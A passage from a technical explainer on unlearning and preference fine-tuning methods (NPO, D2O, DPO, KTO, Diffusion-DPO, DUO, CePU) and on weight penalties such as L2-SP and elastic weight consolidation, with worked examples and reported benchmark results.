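The fading weight greatly slows the collapse. In the same simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that under NPO the parameters' distance from their original values grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. For example, if each step of gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of a flagged answer by 0.1, the log-probability falls by 100 after 1,000 steps and by 200 after 2,000. With NPO at β = 1, it falls by about 5.3 after 1,000 steps and 6.0 after 2,000.

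None of this protects other text by itself. The weight w shortens each step without changing its direction, which depends only on the flagged answers. If lowering the probability of a flagged answer also makes the model worse at arithmetic, that loss does not affect w. Zhang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. When they added ordinary training on text to be kept, the model's general usefulness rose steadily with the strength of that term. Forgetting also improved, up to a point, perhaps because the extra training preserved the pattern of a normal answer while NPO changed the facts in it.

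On TOFU with Llama 2 7B, only NPO and its variants passed the benchmark's test of resemblance to a retrained model when the task was to forget 5 per cent of the authors. At 10 per cent, only NPO combined with training on retained text passed and kept most of the model's usefulness. With some tuning, that combination also passed at 50 and 90 per cent. When forgetting 1 per cent, gradient ascent reached its best score at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. For the main comparison, the researchers took each method at its best point in training. This favours gradient ascent, because an operator has no retrained model to compare with and wouldn't know when to stop.

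### Setting flagged answers against the model's own

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) derive the same loss as NPO, up to a constant, but warn that it leads to what they call catastrophic unlearning. To avoid this, their method, *distributional dispreference optimisation* (D2O), uses the model's own samples in place of the missing preferred answer.

Duan and colleagues had human-preferred answers but discarded them. In the data sets they examined, the preferred answers were often only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones, and some were plainly toxic. Fine-tuning the Alpaca language model on preferred answers alone made it less harmful but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 38.6 to 33.2.

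For each prompt x with a rejected answer y₋, D2O samples K answers y₁ to y_K from the model at various stages of training and minimises

L = −average of log σ( (β/K) Σ log[pθ(yᵢ|x)/p_harm(yᵢ|x)] − α log[pθ(y₋|x)/p_help(y₋|x)] )

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The two reference models are p_harm, a more harmful one such as the original, and p_help, a more helpful one such as the model from the previous round of training. The coefficients α and β weight the two parts. The loss falls when the model's own answers become more likely and when the rejected answer becomes less likely. Averaging over K samples limits the damage from one bad sample.

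The researchers trained Alpaca on only the rejected answers to about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They report that their method trained faster and more stably than ten alternatives, including gradient ascent and DPO, and that its answers were less harmful, more informative and of comparable quality.

D2O needs no human-approved answers, but the model's own answers must be mostly better than the flagged ones, because D2O makes the model's answers more likely without checking them. To get better answers, Duan and colleagues added moral instructions to some of the prompts when sampling, and the samples in effect served as the accepted outputs. This is sensible when the model can already produce good answers but doesn't do so consistently.

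### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so when a flagged output loses probability, other outputs gain it. Ideally, each would gain in proportion to its original probability, as in the rescaled distribution, but gradient ascent doesn't do this even in the simplest possible model.

The earlier generator produces types A, B, C and D in 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of cases, and D is flagged. If the generator has one adjustable score per type and the step size is 1, each step of gradient ascent lowers D's score by 1 minus D's probability and raises every other score by that type's own probability. A's score therefore rises twice as much as C's at the first step, and the gap widens in later steps.

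| | A | B | C | D (flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Ideal: rescaled | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent, 1 step | 46.4% | 31.5% | 19.0% | 3.2% |
| Gradient ascent, 3 steps | 59.1% | 27.8% | 12.8% | 0.2% |
| Gradient ascent, 10 steps | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| NPO with β = 1, 10 steps | 57.8% | 28.2% | 13.6% | 0.3% |

C becomes rarer at the first step, though nobody flagged it. D has almost vanished by the third step, but training keeps pushing it down, and by the tenth the generator produces almost nothing but A. The four scores are independent, so this kind of collapse can happen even when different abilities share no weights. This may partly explain why long gradient ascent ends in one repeated word.

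Ten steps of NPO leave the model close to where three steps of gradient ascent do. With a single flagged output, both methods push the model in the same direction at every point, so NPO follows nearly the same path but slows down along it. NPO improves on stopping gradient ascent early mainly when there are many flagged outputs, because each has its own weight and the push on one can fade while the push on another continues.

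This shift towards already likely outputs is called the *squeezing effect*, and Wang and colleagues credit the analysis to Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) states formally that the lost probability goes mostly to the output that was most likely before the step. The effect is worse when the flagged output was already unlikely, which is why the later steps do the most damage in the four-type example. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences.

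In a language model, the most likely alternatives to a flagged answer are often paraphrases of it. Li and colleagues asked a model trained with NPO which language a fictional author writes in. The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model replied "She mainly writes in English", which states the same fact. To see whether this was typical, they sampled many answers from the original model, grouped them by likelihood and had another language model judge their similarity to the flagged answers. The most likely group was also the most similar. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made that group more likely. The increase lasted under NPO but disappeared under gradient ascent as the whole model broke down.

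Wang and colleagues took the answers a model gave at the end of training and checked, at each saved stage, whether the next update would make those answers more likely. For NPO without any added protection, it did at every stage, in Llama 3.2 models of one and three billion parameters. So the training leads to fairly definite replacement answers, although nobody has specified any. But the updates became less aligned with those answers over the 70 steps, and the researchers suspect that the alignment might not last through longer training. The test can't show whether the replacements are good, because it uses whatever answers the model ended up with as the target.

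They also found that this account doesn't carry over straightforwardly to losses that include positive examples. In DPO, pushing down rejected answers acted mainly as a restraint early in training. It helped determine the final answers only later, and only for prompts unlike the training ones. In two common forms of reinforcement learning, it mostly counteracted the push towards rewarded answers. DPO can also make preferred answers less likely, which *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes to the updates against rejected answers.

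### Methods since 2025

Plain gradient ascent is now mainly a baseline, and NPO, the leading method in 2024, has become one too. Several newer methods try to remove both the flagged answer and answers close to it.

Li and colleagues do this in two ways. One spreads the downward push at each position over the flagged token and the tokens to which the model currently gives the highest probability. The other samples the model's most confident answers to each flagged prompt and adds them to the flagged set. They compared the second method with NPO on TOFU, using three sizes of Llama 3 and three amounts of text to forget. Every run also trained on retained text. On a score that combines forgetting with general usefulness, the second method beat NPO in all nine settings, by 0.01 to 0.07. The margins were smallest for the larger models forgetting 10 per cent of the TOFU authors, where NPO was within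 0.03 of a retrained model. With the eight-billion-parameter model and 1 per cent to forget, the second method scored 0.49, NPO 0.44 and the retrained model 0.62.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) replaces the push with a target. At a chosen position it takes the K likeliest tokens, with scores z₁ to z_K, and minimises

(1/K) Σ (zᵢ − c)²

where c is a fixed value such as the average score over the whole vocabulary. The flagged word and its synonyms all move towards c together, so none of them inherits the others' probability. The loss also has a definite minimum, at which every zᵢ equals c.

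Both methods assume that the model's other likely answers are as unwanted as the flagged one. This is reasonable when the aim is to forget a fact, because most confident answers to the question will contain that fact. It is much less reasonable for flags about tone. If a reviewer flags a rude reply, the model's next most likely reply may be polite, and treating it as flagged too would remove the behaviour the operator wants.

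D2O instead makes the same samples more likely. An operator can choose between the two approaches by having reviewers read a few sampled answers to each flagged prompt. The operator can then add answers that repeat the problem to the flagged set and use approved answers as accepted outputs, so the training no longer has to rely on flags alone.

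## Training on flagged and accepted outputs together

Training on accepted outputs as well as flagged ones gives the model something to produce in place of the flagged ones. The standard method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Each training example has a prompt x, an accepted answer y⁺ and a flagged answer y⁻.

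### From a reward to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model gives every answer a score r(x, y), and fine-tuning maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(pθ‖p0)

over answers that the current model produces. The KL divergence is an output penalty and β is its strength. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. The reward model is only accurate on outputs like those it learned from, and without a penalty the model may end up giving one high-scoring answer every time.

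As in the four-type example, the best possible model under a KL penalty reweights the original probabilities:

p*(y|x) = p0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the normalising constant for prompt x. The formula holds because the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(pθ‖p*). Only the divergence depends on the model's weights, and it reaches its minimum of zero when pθ equals p*. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute p* directly for a language model.

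DPO gets round this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [p*(y|x) / p0(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, puts the probability that a reviewer prefers y⁺ to y⁻ at σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) as before. Both answers have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels in the subtraction. Replacing p* with the model in training, and fitting it to the reviewers' choices, gives the DPO loss:

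L = −average of log σ( β log[pθ(y⁺|x)/p0(y⁺|x)] − β log[pθ(y⁻|x)/p0(y⁻|x)] )

This method needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to six billion parameters. It controlled the sentiment of generated text better than reinforcement learning did, and was at least as good at summarising and answering single questions.

The margin, m, is the difference between the two log-ratios. Each training step raises log pθ(y⁺|x) and lowers log pθ(y⁻|x) with a weight of β · σ(−βm). The factor σ(−βm) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. At a margin of 8 it is 0.31 if β = 0.1 but only 0.018 if β = 0.5, so with a larger β the updates become small at a smaller margin and the model drifts less. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

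The fading push is often the only thing that limits the margin. If reviewers prefer y⁺ in 90 per cent of comparisons, the loss is lowest where βm = log 9, a margin of about 22 at β = 0.1. If they prefer it every time, as they would when flags follow a clear rule such as "no hats", the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no minimum. Such choices imply an infinitely higher reward for the accepted answer, so no finite β can limit the margin.

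### What the loss leaves free

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so very different outcomes can have the same loss. If training raises the log-probability of the accepted answer by 4 and lowers that of the flagged answer by 4, the margin is 4 − (−4) = 8. If it instead lowers the accepted answer's log-probability by 2 and the flagged answer's by 10, the margin is −2 − (−10) = 8 again. At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.37 in both cases, but the accepted answer becomes about 55 times more likely in the first and about 7 times less likely in the second. When both answers lose probability, that probability goes to other answers, which nobody has reviewed.

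The loss also doesn't measure anything outside the pairs. Suppose the only training pair in the four-type example has A as the accepted output and D as the flagged one.

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| D cut tenfold, all rescaled | 44.0% | 33.0% | 22.0% | 1.1% | 2.3 |
| DPO with one adjustable score per type | 70.4% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 1.8% | 2.3 |
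| B and C lost entirely | 97.6% | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 2.3 |

The last three distributions have the same DPO loss, although one is close to the ideal result and another has lost half of what the generator could do. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in DPO through the reference model. That is true of the derivation, where the divergence covers every output the model might produce, but a loss computed on a finite set of pairs compares the model with the original only on the outputs in those pairs.

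Accepted outputs that cover B and C as well as A would rule out the worst case here, but with real models it's harder to cover everything worth keeping. When a flagged output is paired with a closely matched accepted one, the features they share largely cancel in the update, so training doesn't push the model away from them. For the same reason, the pair does little to preserve those shared features.

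### Labels without partners

A user who clicks thumbs-down on a reply flags that output but doesn't supply an accepted one for the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (*KTO*, 2024) propose a loss function for such labels, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gambles. People measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss typically counts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

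Let r = log[pθ(y|x)/p0(y|x)] be the change in an output's log-probability since the start of training. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) writes out the value of each output as

v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z0)) if the output is accepted
v = λ_U · σ(β(z0 − r)) if it is flagged

The loss is the average of λ_D − v over accepted outputs and λ_U − v over flagged ones. The reference point z0 is KL(pθ‖p0), the average of r over the model's own outputs, so an accepted output counts as a gain only if its log-probability has risen by more than this average. The weights λ_D and λ_U replace the fixed figure of 2.25.

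KTO scores each output separately, so it gives different losses in the two cases where DPO gives the same loss. With β = 0.1, both weights at 1 and z0 close to zero, the total loss is 0.80 for the changes (+4, −4) and 0.82 for (−2, −10). Raising λ_D to 2 widens this small gap, with losses of 1.20 and 1.37.

The weights can also compensate for unequal numbers of labels, as *SLIME* (2026) notes. With 100 flagged outputs and 4,900 accepted ones, setting λ_U to 49 times λ_D gives the two groups equal total weight. This also multiplies the influence of each mistaken flag by 49, which makes a second review of the flags more worthwhile.

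KTO partly protects against wrong labels. The gradient on an output's log-probability is proportional to σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), with u = β(r − z0). This is 0.25 when u is zero and 0.045 when u is 3 or −3. If training on thousands of ordinary outputs makes a wrongly flagged one much more likely, its label loses most of its influence. But a correct label also loses influence if the flagged output becomes more likely despite it.

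Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on language models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when they made its training data by splitting each DPO pair into two separately labelled outputs. KTO also matched DPO with up to 90 per cent fewer accepted examples. Flag data usually have the opposite imbalance, with few flagged outputs and many accepted ones, so this result supports using KTO here only indirectly. The tests also measured general answer quality and mathematical reasoning, whereas the goal here is to remove a particular fault. The researchers conclude that no single loss of this family is best in every setting.

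KTO is the natural choice when the flagged and accepted outputs answer different prompts, or when the labels come from user clicks in a deployed system. Pairing such outputs at random for DPO would train the model on accidental differences between them. If an operator can make good matched pairs, DPO is probably better, because a matched pair isolates the fault much more precisely than two unrelated labels do.

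### Noise-prediction error in place of log-probability

DPO and KTO both need the log-probability of an output, which is intractable for a diffusion model because many denoising paths can lead to the same image. In 2023, Bram Wallace and colleagues proposed Diffusion-DPO, which applies the DPO argument to whole denoising paths, for which the log-ratio is a sum over steps. As *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains, applying Jensen's inequality to the convex loss gives an upper bound on the loss for the whole path. The bound is an average over single steps, so each training update can use one step chosen at random. The log-probability of each step then becomes an ordinary noise-prediction error.

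Let x_t be an image with noise ε added, εθ(x_t) the current model's prediction of that noise, and ε0(x_t) the original model's prediction. The change in error is

Δ(x_t) = ‖ε − εθ(x_t)‖² − ‖ε − ε0(x_t)‖²

and the loss for an accepted image x⁺ and a flagged image x⁻ is

L = −average of log σ( −β [Δ(x⁺_t) − Δ(x⁻_t)] )

The signs follow *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The version that Park and colleagues print mistakenly adds the original model's error on the flagged image instead of subtracting it. A better prediction on the accepted image makes Δ(x⁺_t) negative, and a worse prediction on the flagged image makes Δ(x⁻_t) positive. Both changes increase the quantity inside σ and so lower the loss.

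The values of β for diffusion models look very different from those for language models. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) multiplies β in its loss by the number of denoising steps and by a weight that depends on the noise level. Patel and colleagues absorb such factors into β, giving values from 100 to 2,000.

The Diffusion-DPO loss, like the DPO loss, depends only on how much the model's error changes on the accepted image relative to the flagged one. Suppose the original model's error is 0.100 on both images. A fine-tuned model with errors of 0.099 on the accepted image and 0.105 on the flagged one has the same loss as a model with errors of 0.104 and 0.110, although the second model has become worse at both.

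The derivation also makes an approximation by averaging over paths made by adding noise to the finished image, instead of the denoising paths the model would take to reach it. The log-ratios then compare evidence lower bounds instead of likelihoods. Heng and Soh's warning about lowering a bound therefore applies again, and only generating new images can show whether the removal has worked.

KTO also has a diffusion version, which makes the same substitution. According to *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026), it can train on batches that contain only accepted or only rejected samples. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) tested it on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a separate good-or-bad label for each image. Human judges preferred the fine-tuned model's images to the original model's 75 per cent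 of the time and to Diffusion-DPO's 69 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that unpaired labels can work for images, but the judges compared whole images and did not check whether a particular unwanted feature had been removed.

### Direct Unlearning Optimization

Park and colleagues' method, *Direct Unlearning Optimization* (DUO), uses Diffusion-DPO to remove unsafe content, training on matched pairs of unsafe and safe images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with low-rank adapters, which leave a weight matrix unchanged and add the product of two much thinner, trainable matrices, here of rank 32. They put no adapters in the layers where the text prompt enters the network, because they wanted the model to lose the visual features themselves. A model that has only learned to ignore certain words may still draw the same thing when a user words the request differently.

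In preliminary experiments, they found that the KL term built into DPO did not preserve the model's other abilities well enough. The four-type example suggests why, since the loss places no direct limit on drift outside the pairs. They therefore added an explicit output penalty:

L_prior = ‖ε0(x_T) − εθ(x_T)‖²

Here x_T is pure noise, and the full loss is the Diffusion-DPO loss plus λ · L_prior. Park and colleagues apply the penalty only at pure noise because x_T contains no trace of any image. At lower noise levels, an unsafe image is partly visible, and a penalty there would train the model to complete it as the original model did. The drawback is that the penalty restrains the later steps only indirectly, through the weights they share with the first step.

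An ablation supports the added term. At a similar rate of removal, models trained with it stayed much closer to the original, especially when β was small. Without it, a small β damaged images for ordinary prompts beyond recognition. The KL term is still needed, because even with the added term, letting β approach zero degraded the images somewhat and changed unrelated ones.

Park and colleagues tested whether their fine-tuned model would still produce nudity when given several sets of hostile prompts, some of them optimised with access to the model's weights. A detector found no nudity in nearly 90 per cent of the resulting images. At the same settings, the model's ordinary images stayed about as close to the original model's as those from the best rival method. Park and colleagues recommend β = 500 if attackers can only submit prompts and β = 250 if attackers have the weights.

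| Model | FID after removing nudity |
|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 13.52 |
| DUO, β = 500 | 13.65 |
| DUO, β = 250 | 13.59 |
| UCE (rival method) | 13.95 |
| SPM (rival method) | 14.05 |
| ESD (rival method) | 14.07 |

These scores come from 30,000 captions of everyday scenes. The match between picture and caption, measured by a separate network called CLIP, also hardly changed, falling from 30.95 to 30.84 at β = 250. The paper gives 19.88 for β = 500, but that is probably a misprint, since the model drifts further from the original at β = 250 and still scores 30.84.

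Park and colleagues found violence harder to remove than nudity, which they think is because violence is more abstract. Training on it as a single concept did not work well, so they trained separate adapters for blood, suffering, guns and horror and then merged them. The merged model blocked a smaller share of violent images than the nudity model did of nude ones, and the trade-off was steeper, with an FID of 13.37 at β = 1,000 and 18.28 at β = 500. They also warn that removing a concept can affect harmless things that look very similar to it, and suggest adding pairs that contain such look-alikes.

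Part of the preservation credited to the KL constraint at large β may just be the result of less training. Whenever Park and colleagues raised β, they divided the learning rate by the same factor to offset the larger gradients. But they used Adam, an optimiser that already largely cancels the overall size of the gradients, so the runs with a large β probably took much smaller steps. They kept the learning rate fixed in a further experiment on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, where removing nudity slightly improved FID, from 21.83 to 21.26 at β = 500 and 20.49 at β = 250.

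### Models that draw in a few steps

Many image generators now in use are *few-step distilled* models, trained to imitate an ordinary diffusion model in 2 to 8 denoising steps instead of 50 to 100. Patel and colleagues found that Diffusion-DPO and DUO work less well on these models, which they attribute to noise-prediction error.

In an ordinary diffusion model, a noise prediction implies a prediction of the clean image:

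f(x_t) = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · εθ(x_t)) / √α_t

where α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The squared error of the predicted image is then exactly (1 − α_t)/α_t times the squared error of the predicted noise. Making one worse makes the other worse in proportion, so noise-prediction error is a good proxy for what the model draws. Some few-step models instead output a blend of this prediction and the noisy input, with proportions that depend on the noise level. The two errors are then no longer proportional, and training can increase the noise error on a flagged image without changing the finished picture as intended.

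This can't be the whole explanation, because Patel and colleagues also tried using the error of the predicted image directly, which avoids the conversion, and that worked poorly too. They argue that neither error captures how few-step models generate. These models determine the final image almost at once, and many learn to do so through a *consistency* requirement that predictions from different points on the same denoising path must agree.

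Their method, *Consistency-enforced Preference-driven Unlearning* (CePU), measures this agreement. It takes one image and one sample of noise, and makes two noisy versions x_t and x_s, where s is 20 steps less noisy than t out of 1,000. The change in inconsistency since the start of training is

Δ_C = ‖fθ(x_t) − fθ(x_s)‖² − ‖f0(x_t) − f0(x_s)‖²

where f0 is the original model's prediction. CePU puts Δ_C in place of Δ in the Diffusion-DPO loss. Training makes the predictions agree better for accepted images and worse for flagged ones. It treats the less noisy prediction fθ(x_s) as a fixed target, so that only one side of the comparison moves.

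CePU's connection to likelihood is looser than DPO's, and the case for the method rests on experiments. The differences between neighbouring predictions, from the noisiest down to the clean image, add up to the total prediction error. Squaring that total gives the squared differences plus products of differences at separate steps, and CePU drops the products because it can't estimate them from a single pair of neighbours. Patel and colleagues call the result a "heuristic surrogate" and say that it may even have the wrong sign. In their example, the current model's two differences are 1 and −1, and the original model's are 0 and 1. The current model's differences cancel, so its total error is 0, while the original model's is 1. The exact reward is therefore +0.5, but CePU's is −0.5 because it adds up the squares and misses the cancellation.

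CePU also has a retention term to limit drift:

L_RET = average of ‖fθ(x⁺_t, c⁺) − f0(x⁺_s, c⁺)‖²

Here c⁺ is an acceptable prompt, such as "a man" in place of a celebrity's name, and x⁺ is the matching accepted image. The term keeps the model's predictions for accepted images close to the original's. Unlike DUO's penalty, it covers many noise levels. It can do this without protecting the flagged content because it uses only accepted images, but it doesn't directly protect anything absent from those images. Its strength λ is 100 for removing celebrities and 10 for removing nudity. Patel and colleagues chose these values using some of the tasks on which they report results, which slightly favours their method.

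The removal of Angelina Jolie from DreamShaper-V8-LCM, a few-step model, was tested by counting how often a face classifier recognised her and four other celebrities.

| Method | β | Jolie recognised | Others recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 60.9% | 68.0% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 250 | 0% | 8.6% |
| DUO | 250 | 0% | 26.2% |
| DUO | 500 | 29.7% | 59.8% |
| SafetyDPO (another preference method) | 250 | 0% | 32.8% |
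| SafetyDPO | 500 | 20.3% | 61.3% |
| CePU | 250 | 0% | 32.4% |
| CePU | 1,000 | 0% | 55.1% |

If the operator needs Jolie removed completely, CePU is clearly the best of these methods, because with the others the model loses at least half of its ability to draw other celebrities. Its advantage is smaller if partial removal is acceptable. Patel and colleagues summarise each result by the harmonic mean of the removal rate and the recognition rate for the other celebrities. CePU scores 71.0 in their main comparison, against 49.4 for SafetyDPO at β = 250, but SafetyDPO reaches 69.3 at β = 500. That gap of 1.7 points is small for a test with 64 images per celebrity, where a single image of Jolie changes her recognition rate by 1.6 points. For Brad Pitt on the same model, CePU leads the best setting of any other preference method by a more convincing margin, 73.9 to 64.2.

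To test nudity removal, Patel and colleagues counted exposed body parts in images from six sets of prompts, many of them hostile. In DreamShaper-V8-LCM, CePU reduced the count from 3,120 to 130 and DUO reduced it to 301. DUO changed ordinary pictures less, with an average visual difference from the original of 0.054, compared with 0.083 for CePU. In SD-Turbo, another few-step model, CePU reduced the count from 876 to 6 and DUO reduced it to 98, with about the same change to ordinary pictures. SD-Turbo's developers did not use consistency training, so CePU seems to work for a broader reason than the one that motivated it. Patel and colleagues relied on automatic detectors throughout and removed only one concept at a time.

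Applying CePU directly to a distilled model takes about 15 minutes on one A5000, a workstation graphics card. The alternative is to fine-tune the ordinary model and then distil it again. When Patel and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using DUO for the removal, the distillation took about 24 hours on four A5000s. This route reduced detections of nudity on one set of prompts from 291 to 20. CePU reduced them from 290 to 19 in an already distilled version, with nearly the same match between pictures and captions.

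Preference methods are less suited to removing an object such as a golf ball, which has no obvious replacement, than to removing nudity, where a dressed figure can replace a naked one. For objects, Patel and colleagues drop the accepted image from the preference loss, as negative preference optimisation does, and rely on the retention term to protect everything else. They removed ten kinds of object from DreamShaper-V8-LCM, one at a time. On average, a classifier then recognised the removed object in 0 per cent of its pictures and the other nine in 60.9 per cent of theirs, compared with 62.2 per cent before. FADE, a method that doesn't use preferences, had similar results, at 0.1 and 59.3 per cent.

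## Penalising movement of the weights

DUO and CePU limit drift by comparing outputs, which requires choosing the images or noise to compare them on. A weight penalty needs only a copy of the original weights. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, call the plain squared penalty, ½ Σ (θi − θ0,i)², L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". They compare it with ordinary weight decay, ½ Σ θi², which pulls every weight towards zero. Weight decay is sensible for a network that starts from random weights, but in fine-tuning it causes drift. Suppose a weight starts at 3 and doesn't affect the loss on the new data. L2-SP leaves it at 3, while weight decay gradually pulls it to zero and removes whatever it contributed to the original model.

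If the data do give a reason to move, L2-SP settles on a compromise. Suppose the training loss is a parabola in one weight, with curvature h and its lowest point at w*. Starting from w0, the penalised optimum is

w = (h · w* + λ · w0) / (h + λ)

With w0 = 3, w* = 3.4 and h = λ = 1, this gives 3.2. Weight decay of the same strength gives 1.7, which is much further from the original than the 3.4 reached with no penalty.

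The removal loss used in gradient ascent on flagged outputs has no minimum, but adding the penalty can create one. If the removal loss falls at a steady rate g as a weight moves, a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance puts the minimum at a distance of g/λ from the original weight. This holds only near the original, because in a deep network the removal loss can fall faster than the squared distance grows.

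Li and colleagues tested L2-SP on image classifiers. They took networks trained on ImageNet (photographs of objects) or Places 365 (photographs of scenes) and fine-tuned them on new tasks. They then put the original final layer back and measured how much accuracy each network had lost on its original task. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was 76.7 per cent on ImageNet and 54.7 per cent on Places 365.

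| New task | Points lost with weight decay | With L2-SP | With L2-SP and Fisher weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Dog breeds | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 30 examples per class | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Objects, 60 examples per class | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

L2-SP also raised accuracy on the new tasks by between 1.1 and 4.6 points. Some of the difference in the table may be due to weight decay lowering accuracy, since the table has no column for training without a penalty. The tasks suited L2-SP better than removal does, because a network that can recognise objects already has most of what it needs to recognise dog breeds, while removal trains a model against something it learned to do.

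### Elastic weight consolidation

L2-SP applies the same penalty to a change of 0.1 in any weight, although a language model may depend heavily on one weight and hardly at all on another. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each weight its own penalty. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) derives EWC from Bayes' rule.

Suppose a network has learned from data A and must now learn from data B. If A and B are independent given the weights, then

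log p(θ|A, B) = log p(B|θ) + log p(θ|A) + constant

The term log p(B|θ) is the usual training objective on the new data. The old data enter only through log p(θ|A), which measures how plausible each setting of the weights is in light of A. Nobody can compute this for a large network, so EWC uses the Laplace approximation. Training on A should have left the weights at a peak of log p(θ|A). The slope is zero at a peak, so close to θ0 the function looks like an upside-down parabola:

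log p(θ|A) ≈ constant − ½ (θ − θ0)ᵀ H (θ − θ0)

The matrix H contains the curvatures. EWC replaces it with the Fisher information matrix F, which has the same value at a good optimum apart from a factor for the number of training examples, and which needs only first derivatives. The penalty strength λ absorbs that factor. For a network with a million weights F has a trillion entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, with one entry Fi per weight. The loss becomes

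L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fi (θi − θ0,i)²

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. Plain training on the second task destroyed performance on the first. An equal penalty on all weights protected the first task much better but stopped the network from learning the second properly, while EWC let it learn both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found much less forgetting with EWC but slightly less efficient learning of new tasks.

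Fisher weighting probably mattered more here than it did for Li and colleagues, where it saved only about half a point, because shuffled pixels force large changes on the network, so it matters which weights change. Classifying dog breeds takes smaller changes, and an equal penalty on all weights leaves enough room for them. Removing one narrow feature may also take only small changes, while removing something as broad as nudity may take large ones.

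### The Fisher penalty as an estimate of output change

The Fisher information of a weight is the average squared slope of the log-probability with respect to that weight, over outputs x from the model itself:

Fi = average of (∂ log pθ(x) / ∂θi)², taken at θ0

A weight's Fisher information is close to zero if nudging the weight hardly changes the probability of anything the model produces. The full matrix F also has an entry for each pair of weights, which is the average product of the log-probability's slopes with respect to those two weights.

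This connects a distance between weights to a distance between outputs. Write Δ for the change in the weights and expand KL(pθ0‖pθ0+Δ) in powers of Δ. The constant term is zero, because at Δ = 0 the two distributions are the same. The linear term is also zero, since KL divergence is never negative and so has a minimum at Δ = 0. The first term that survives is quadratic, and its matrix of second derivatives is F:

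KL(pθ0‖pθ0+Δ) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

*FAdam* (2024) gives this derivation in full. According to *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), swapping the two distributions gives the same quadratic term, and the error is of third order in Δ. The direction of the KL divergence therefore makes almost no difference for small moves. EWC's penalty is λ times this estimate with the off-diagonal entries dropped, so it roughly approximates an output penalty without needing outputs during training.

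Suppose a model has two weights, with Fisher values of 10 and 0.1, and increasing either weight reduces the removal loss at a rate of 1. With λ = 100, EWC's optimum moves each weight by 1/(λFi), so the sensitive weight moves by 0.001 and the insensitive one by 0.1. A plain squared penalty would move both equally. In the table, the plain penalty's strength is chosen so that the removal loss falls by as much as it does under EWC.

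| | Move in weight 1 (F = 10) | Move in weight 2 (F = 0.1) | Fall in removal loss | Squared distance | Estimated KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.0100 | 0.0005 |
| Equal moves | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | 0.101 | 0.0051 | 0.0129 |

The equal moves give about half the squared distance but change the outputs about 25 times as much. In this case, the plain squared distance wrongly ranks the model whose outputs changed more as closer to the original.

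Fisher weighting also deals with the rescaling problem in ReLU networks. If a unit's incoming weights are multiplied by ten and its outgoing weights divided by ten, an incoming weight has to move ten times as far to produce the same functional change, so the L2-SP penalty for that change is 100 times larger. The Fisher value of that weight falls by a factor of 100, so the EWC penalty stays the same.

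Large Fisher values require care with the learning rate. *Forget About It* (2025) shows that a separate gradient step on the EWC penalty moves each weight back towards its original value by a fraction of the distance equal to the learning rate times λFi. For the sensitive weight above, λFi is 1,000, so a learning rate of 0.001 restores the original value in one step. With a learning rate above 0.002, the step overshoots so far that the weight ends up further from its original value than it started.

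### Estimating the Fisher information

An operator who has the model but not its training data can still estimate the diagonal Fisher, because the definition calls for the model's own outputs:

1. Draw an output x from the original model. If the model takes prompts, choose a prompt first.
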